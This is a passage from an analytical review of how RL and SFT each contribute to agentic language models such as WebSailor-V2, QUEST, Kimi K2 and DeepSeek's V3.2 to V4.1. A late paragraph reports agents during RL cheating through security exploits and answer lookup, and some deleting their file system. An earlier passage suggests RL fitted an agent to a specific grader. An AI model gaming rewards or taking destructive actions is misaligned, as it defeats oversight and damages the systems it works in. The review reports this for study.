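*WebSailor-V2* comes from the same lab and fills much of this gap. Li and colleagues trained a model of the same size with a similar SFT stage and RL method, and tested it in a ReAct scaffold after each stage. They started from a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that Alibaba had already trained to reason at length. In the table below, GAIA is a set of questions that require tools, and xbench-DeepSearch tests web search.

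| Benchmark | After SFT | After RL | Gain in pass@1 | Gain in pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 24.4% | 35.3% | 10.9 | 7.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 28.3% | 44.1% | 15.8 | 12.2 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 61.7% | 73.7% | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| GAIA | 66.0% | 74.1% | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 23.9% | 30.6% | 6.7 | not reported |

This is good evidence that RL improved the SFT model. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so a gain of 10.9 points is unlikely to be chance. The GAIA result is weaker evidence because the team used only 103 questions, and the gain amounts to about eight of them. The team also tracked scores on both versions of BrowseComp during training. If it used those scores to choose the final checkpoint, they may be slightly too high. There is no control with more SFT on the same questions, so more SFT might have produced the same gains.

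Li and colleagues argue that RL expands what the model can solve on hard benchmarks, because pass@3 rises along with pass@1, and that on easier ones it mostly makes the model more reliable. The claim about easier benchmarks seems right, but testing the claim about hard ones requires more than three attempts per question. If RL raised the chance of solving a question from 5% to 30%, pass@3 would rise from 14% to 66%, even though the SFT model could already solve it occasionally.

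The team considers SFT essential for a model this small, because an untrained agent would almost never solve a hard question. DeepSWE skipped this stage, but its starting model could already solve some of its tasks.

Both Alibaba teams conclude that the data and a stable environment matter more than the choice of RL algorithm. Li and colleagues tried many algorithms and tricks but don't publish a comparison. They do report that a model trained directly on BrowseComp's test questions did substantially worse than one trained on their synthetic questions. They suspect that the human-written questions were too few and too inconsistent to learn from. This result supports their view of data but provides little evidence about algorithms. Fixing mismatches in the training software made Liu and colleagues' runs with coding agents far more successful, which fits the claim about stability.

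### QUEST: RL that helped with reports more than facts

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a broader kind of research agent, which has to find facts, support its claims with citations and write long reports. The team, mostly from Ohio State University, trained it from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with mid-training, SFT and RL. During SFT, the model imitated Tongyi DeepResearch, so it may have picked up some of what Alibaba's agent learned through RL.

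A plain 0 or 1 doesn't suit a report, so the reward comes from a tree of criteria that a program or another model can check. Citations add up to a quarter of the total:

R = 0.75 × rubric score + 0.25 × rubric score × share of checked citations that support their claims

An agent therefore can't earn credit for good citations in an answer that fails the task. If a report scores 0.8 on the rubric and half its citations hold up, the reward is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

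The OSU NLP Group's model card *QUEST 35B SFT* gives scores for the model after SFT alone. The group also published a card for the version with mid-training and SFT. The final column comes from Xie and colleagues.

| Benchmark | SFT | Mid-training and SFT | Mid-training, SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (facts) | 83.5% | 83.2% | 80.8% |
| Mind2Web 2 (answers with citations) | 26.5% | 29.9% | 30.7% |
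| DeepResearch Bench (reports) | 36.4% | 39.7% | 48.2% |
| LiveResearchBench (reports) | 64.7% | 65.5% | 68.2% |

RL clearly improved report scores on DeepResearch Bench, but the team had based its report reward on that benchmark's four main criteria: instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. Scores on the other report benchmark rose by only 2.7 points. RL may have taught the agent to satisfy a particular kind of grader as well as to write better reports.

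The fall on GAIA amounts to only two or three questions, but Xie and colleagues also saw a slight fall on Humanity's Last Exam. They suggest that training for readable reports weakened the model's general reasoning, and their group recommends the version without RL to anyone who only needs factual answers.

The training tasks may also have been too hard. RL used 864 fact-finding tasks that Tongyi DeepResearch had failed in every attempt. Partial credit lets an agent learn something from such tasks, but in the travel-planning experiment by Wu and colleagues, training on hard tasks alone also produced the worst agent.

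This shows that RL after SFT can fail to improve factual research even when it improves something else. It doesn't refute the *WebSailor-V2* result, because the two teams used different rewards, tasks and starting models.

In this project, the starting model affected factual scores more than RL did. Xie and colleagues applied the same recipe to the older Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is about the same size. The version built on Qwen3.5 scored 37.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 24.6% for the version built on the older model, and 45.5% on BrowseComp, compared with 37.0%.

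By 2026, general-purpose models of similar size had overtaken Alibaba's specialised agent. *SearchArt* lists Qwen3.5-27B at 61.0% on BrowseComp before any further training and 70.1% after Huawei's SFT and RL, but doesn't give separate results for the two stages. The first score comes from the model's developer, while Huawei measured the second itself. Xie and colleagues repeatedly got lower scores for another Qwen3.5 model than the developer had published, even after following its stated method. Huawei's gain could therefore be larger or smaller than the 9 points it reports.

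### What the scaffold adds after training

Alibaba's Heavy Mode improves Tongyi DeepResearch without changing its weights. Several agents work on the same question in parallel, each keeping a running report. A separate model then reads their final reports and writes one answer. The short reports make this practical, since two or three full histories could exceed the model's context limit.

Heavy Mode raised the score on BrowseComp from 43.4% to 58.3% and on Humanity's Last Exam from 32.9% to 38.3%. The 14.9-point gain on BrowseComp is larger than the 10.9 points that RL added to WebSailor-V2 on the same benchmark, but answering each question takes several times as much compute. The gain also combines the effects of parallel attempts and the running report, which the team doesn't test separately.

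The agent's pass@3, the score a perfect judge would get by choosing among three ordinary attempts, helps explain why the two gains differ. It was 59.6% on BrowseComp, which Heavy Mode nearly matched, and 45.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, where Heavy Mode scored well below it. BrowseComp answers are easy to check once found, but there may be no simple way to tell which of several answers to an expert question is right.

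*Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect for ASearcher, an agent trained with RL alone, starting from QwQ-32B, a model that had already been through RL for reasoning. With basic search tools, ASearcher scored 58.1% on GAIA and 51.1% on xbench-DeepSearch. Adding a tool that uses DeepSeek-V3 to summarise pages, and combining the answers from 16 parallel rollouts, raised the scores to 71.8% and 75.0% with no further training.

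A limit on context length can greatly affect an agent's score. WebSailor-V2 scored about 16% on BrowseComp when Li and colleagues allowed it 32,000 tokens of context, and 35.3% when they allowed it 128,000.

QUEST is the most surprising example because the simpler scaffold scored higher. Its context manager uses GPT-5-mini to compress the history and sort findings into trusted, untrusted and uncertain. Xie and colleagues also tried deleting the entire history whenever it grew too long and restarting the agent, which raised the BrowseComp score from 45.5% to 64.6%. Restarting may help an agent escape a bad line of search, and it may also use more computation.

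Xie and colleagues still prefer the structured summary for training, because an agent that loses its history also loses facts it has already checked. But the cruder method did much better at test time, which fits Sutton's argument against intricate designs. The cruder method is also a choice made by engineers, and it raised BrowseComp scores more than RL did for WebSailor-V2.

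## General-purpose models: Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's models

Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's models chat, write and solve mathematics problems as well as working as agents. Their developers train them for all these tasks together, so the effect of agentic RL is harder to isolate than in a specialised agent such as DeepSWE.

### DeepSeek-R1: RL without tools

The Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It had trained the model with RL on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming. R1 used no tools during this training, but it learned to reason at length before answering.

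Scores collected by Wei and colleagues give some idea of how much this helps with software repair. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V3, the lab's general model at the time, solved 42.0% of the tasks and R1 solved 49.2%. Both models have the same size and architecture, and both used Agentless, a fixed repair pipeline.

The 7.2-point gap is only a rough measure of what RL added, because V3 is not R1's starting model. Both were trained from the same pretrained model, but V3 had also been through SFT and RL, including training on reasoning data from an early R1-type model. R1's training also included SFT. R1 writes much more text per answer, so part of the gap comes from test-time scaling. Wei and colleagues took the scores from a leaderboard and the developers' reports, so the settings may differ too. Because Agentless fixes the order of the steps, the comparison is weak evidence of how well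 either model would run the loop itself.

### Does RL create new ability?

Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that this kind of RL mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. Their RL-trained models had a higher pass@1 than the starting models, but with enough attempts per problem, the starting models solved as many problems, and often more. DeepSeek had reported a similar result in *DeepSeekMath*, where RL improved majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k.

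For example, suppose the starting model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%. GRPO can plausibly cause this, because with eight rollouts per group, 85% of the groups for the second problem contain no success and provide no training signal, while training on the first problem keeps changing the model's behavior.

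Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. A model that attempts a mathematics problem hundreds of times will sometimes reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, RL-trained models kept their lead at large k. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, reports that longer RL on more varied tasks produced a model that solved some problems that its starting model failed on every attempt.

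These experiments mostly concern single answers, and the argument changes for long agent tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent gets each step right with probability 0.8, and any mistake makes the attempt fail. The agent then succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If RL raises the probability per step to 0.95, it succeeds about once in 13. The starting model could in principle have solved the task by repeated sampling, but 70,000 attempts would be too expensive.

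Training directly on that task with RL wouldn't work either, since every attempt in nearly every group would fail. But the same starting model would solve a 10-step task 11% of the time, which is often enough for RL to work. If the skill carries over, training on short tasks can make long ones solvable. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can recover from mistakes. But for an agent, becoming more reliable at each step can amount to becoming able to do new tasks.

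Measurements on actual agents leave the matter open. Li and colleagues' pass@3 gains for WebSailor-V2, for example, are compatible with both views.

### Kimi K2: imitation first, then RL

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active for each token. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot first taught it to use tools through SFT on synthetic recordings.

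To make the recordings, the team collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones. It created thousands of agents with different prompts and tools, then wrote tasks for each agent, along with a rubric that defined success. Language models played the users, and a simulator generated the tools' responses, keeping track of what earlier calls had changed and sometimes returning partial failures. A judge model checked each recording against the rubric, and the team kept only the successes. For coding, where a simulation might be too inaccurate, the agents ran real code in sandboxes (isolated computing environments).

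In the RL stage, K2 attempted software tasks built from GitHub issues and pull requests, with rewards based on unit tests. The system could run over 10,000 sandboxes at once. For mathematics, science and logic, the team used the SFT model's pass@k to choose problems of moderate difficulty. For writing and other tasks without a checkable answer, K2 judged pairs of its own responses using rubrics. The team kept training K2 as a judge on tasks with checkable answers, so that its judgments would improve along with its responses.

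K2's RL method differs somewhat from GRPO. For a response with reward r in a group with mean reward r̄, it minimises

(r − r̄ − c × log(p_new / p_old))²

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the response before and after the update, and c is a constant. In the earlier example of two successes in eight rollouts, r̄ is 0.25. With c = 1, the expression is zero for a success when it has become e^0.75, or about 2.1, times as likely, and for a failure when it has become 0.78 times as likely. The reward therefore sets a target for how far each probability should move. A larger c makes the targets more cautious.

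Moonshot writes that RL "is believed to have better token efficiency and generalization than SFT", but the report's main results don't test this. They include scores for the pretrained model and the finished one, on largely different benchmarks, but not for the model after SFT and before RL. Even a score for that model would not fully isolate RL's effect, because Moonshot added a supervised loss on hand-picked examples to the RL stage to stop the model from forgetting them.

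The results suggest that K2's post-training as a whole taught it to work in a loop. Moonshot tested several models on SWE-bench Verified in two settings. In Agentless, the models made a single edit without tests, and in the other setting they worked as agents with a command line and an editor. The agent score for Claude Opus 4 comes from Anthropic.

| Model | Agentless | Agent, one attempt | Difference in points |
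|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.0% | 72.5% | +19.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 54.6% | +13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 36.6% | 38.8% | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.4% | 34.4% | −5.0 |

K2 gained 14 points from the loop, which gives a model more chances to find the right file and correct its mistakes, while the DeepSeek and Qwen models of the time gained little or nothing. K2's SFT recordings could explain its gain as well as its RL. Using an internal verifier to choose among several attempts raised K2's score further, to 71.6%.

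K2 Thinking followed in November 2025. It reasons between tool calls, and Moonshot said it could make 200 to 300 calls in a row. For K2.5, in January 2026, Moonshot used RL to train a lead agent that hands parts of a task to parallel sub-agents. K3.1 Pro came out in October 2026, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). DeepSeek's reports list SWE-bench Verified scores of 71.3% for K2 Thinking and 80.2% for K2.6, but these models differ from K2 in too many ways to tell how much RL contributed to the rise.

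### DeepSeek-V3.2: RL on synthetic tasks

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes RL on about 85,000 agent tasks:

| Type of task | Number | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real |
| Software repair | 24,667 | Real |
| Problems solved by running code | 5,908 | Real |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Synthetic |

DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each of six areas, including coding agents and search agents, using large amounts of RL. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which was slightly weaker than the specialists until a last stage of RL closed the gap. That stage combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. This post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining, and DeepSeek reports that performance kept improving as the RL budget grew.

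An agent built the 1,827 synthetic environments. Given a topic such as travel planning, it collected data from the web into a database and wrote tools for querying it. It then wrote an easy task, a program to check answers, and a solution that could reach the data only through the tools. The agent made the task harder step by step, adding tools if necessary. One finished task, which is hard to solve but easy to check, is to plan a three-day trip in which the budget for meals on the second day depends on the price of that night's hotel.

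DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This removed broken tasks and those too hard to learn from, but it also means that success on the training tasks can't show that RL taught the model to solve tasks it never could before. The remaining tasks were still difficult. On a sample of 50, the earlier V3.2-Exp solved 12% in one attempt and 26% in four, while GPT-5 solved 62% and 82%.

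DeepSeek then tested whether RL on the synthetic general tasks improves performance on other tasks. It started from V3.2-SFT, the checkpoint after SFT, and applied RL only on the synthetic tasks. It turned off the model's long reasoning to exclude the effect of longer thinking. DeepSeek tested the model on Tau2Bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer, and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which test the use of real software tools. It says the model's RL did not include these benchmarks' environments or tools.

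The report describes "substantial" improvements over V3.2-SFT on all three benchmarks, but shows the scores only in a chart. The finished V3.2 scored 77.2% on Tau2Bench, 26.5% on MCP-Mark and 38.6% on MCP-Universe with long reasoning turned off, but its RL involved much more training than the experiment did.

This is the best evidence from any of these general-purpose models, because it compares one checkpoint before and after a single kind of RL on unfamiliar tasks. However, there was no control trained with more SFT on the same tasks. In its main Tau2Bench tests, DeepSeek also had the model under test play the customer. If it did the same here, RL changed the customer as well as the agent, and some of the gain could come from a clearer or more cooperative customer.

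DeepSeek also found that RL limited to code and search did not improve scores on these benchmarks, although practice with many different tools did transfer. The code-and-search result comes from V3.2-Exp, a separate, earlier release, so differences in SFT data could play a part. If the finding holds, it counts against the idea that RL generalises well regardless of the tasks used in training.

V3.2's search score depended on how the scaffold managed the context. The model scored 51.4% on BrowseComp with an ordinary context limit and 67.6% when the scaffold deleted all earlier tool calls each time the context was nearly full. Summarising the history instead gave 60.2%. Xie and colleagues saw the same advantage for deletion with QUEST, so it doesn't seem to be specific to one agent.

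### V4: learning from specialists token by token

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the specialists, each trained with SFT and then GRPO, but drops the final stage of mixed RL. In its place DeepSeek uses on-policy distillation to combine more than ten specialists into one model. The final model, or student, makes its own rollouts. At each token, training compares the student's probabilities for every possible next token with those of the relevant specialist, and moves the student towards the specialist. The quantity it minimises is

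L = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ specialist i)

where wᵢ is the weight given to each specialist and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

GRPO reinforces even the wasted steps in a successful rollout. Distillation makes a wasted step, such as opening the wrong file, less likely if the specialist would have acted differently. Unlike ordinary SFT, it also teaches the student what to do after its own mistakes, because the student wrote the text leading up to each token. But the specialists have to be good already, so RL is still needed to find better behaviour, only earlier, when the specialists are trained. DeepSeek doesn't score the specialists separately in the report.

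V4-Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.1% for V3.2. V4-Pro also has more than twice as many parameters, a new architecture and new pretraining, so the difference in scores is almost no evidence about the effect of the change in method.

If a computer fails during a long rollout, restarting the rollout from scratch biases the model toward brevity, because short rollouts are more likely to finish before a failure. DeepSeek therefore logs every token and resumes where the rollout stopped.

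### V4.1-Flash: the same method with better tasks

In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), DeepSeek credits "essentially all of the observed gains" in post-training to sets of tasks and environments that are larger, more varied and easier to check. The report introduces no new training algorithm.

Much of the work went into having models build those tasks. DeepSeek trains its model to write them and rewards it for making them difficult and correct. Some tasks recreate failures that employees reported while using the model at work. For coding tasks, one agent designs the task, another sets up the environment, several attempt it, and another looks for errors and ways to cheat. DeepSeek then trains the model in several scaffolds and, in the final stage, distills from more than 40 teacher models.

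The report allows only a rough comparison, because it has no experiment that changes the tasks while keeping the pretrained model the same. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash performed about as well as the much larger V4-Pro on DeepSeek's tests. The table gives scores after post-training. DeepSWE v1.1 is a coding benchmark from Datacurve, not Agentica's agent of the same name, and Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks.

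| Benchmark | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 54.4% | 62.7% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.7% | 87.9% | 90.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 7.6% | 11.8% | 30.0% |
| AutomationBench (general agent tasks) | 37.7% | 43.2% | 54.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only, no tools | 37.8% | 42.7% | 39.1% |

V4.1-Flash beats V4-Pro on every agent benchmark in the table but trails it on the exam without tools, as one would expect if the gains came from better agent training rather than a better model overall. However, the pretrained V4.1-Flash model was also better than V4-Pro's at predicting DeepSeek's internal code and documents, which could help it as an agent too.

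DeepSeek also ran the finished model in eight scaffold configurations, with the same weights and tasks. Its score on DeepSWE v1.1 ranged from 65.5% to 74.2%, a spread of 8.7 points. The gap between V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash was 11.5 points. Raising the reasoning effort from 25 to 100 on DeepSeek's scale added 8.2 points on the same benchmark. Even for a model trained across scaffolds, a difference in scaffold or effort can therefore change the score by almost as much as a new generation of training.

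Stronger agents also make it harder to keep the reward reliable. During RL, DeepSeek often saw agents try to cheat, for example by exploiting recently disclosed security flaws or getting answers from servers that supply software packages. Some deleted the file system they were working in. DeepSeek now restricts what each sandbox can reach and counts a crash the agent causes as a failure.

### Distillation as a rival explanation

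Distillation, in the broad sense of training a model on another model's outputs, makes the effects of SFT and RL harder to separate in all these systems. Moonshot generated some of K2's SFT data with its earlier K1.5, which had been trained with RL. DeepSeek distilled V3.2 from specialist models that had also been trained with RL. In both cases, the checkpoint "before RL" already has some of the benefits of RL, so using it as the baseline would understate RL's total contribution.

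Distilling another company's models would have the opposite effect on a comparison between a pretrained model and a finished one, because skills copied from a competitor could be mistaken for the results of RL. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

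Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The published training reports don't show how large a factor it was. Nobody outside the labs knows everything that went into the SFT data, so the dispute casts doubt on any attempt to credit RL with K2's 65.8% or V4-Pro's 80.6%. It matters much less for DeepSeek's experiment with synthetic tasks, because anything V3.2-SFT learned from other models, it learned before the experiment began.
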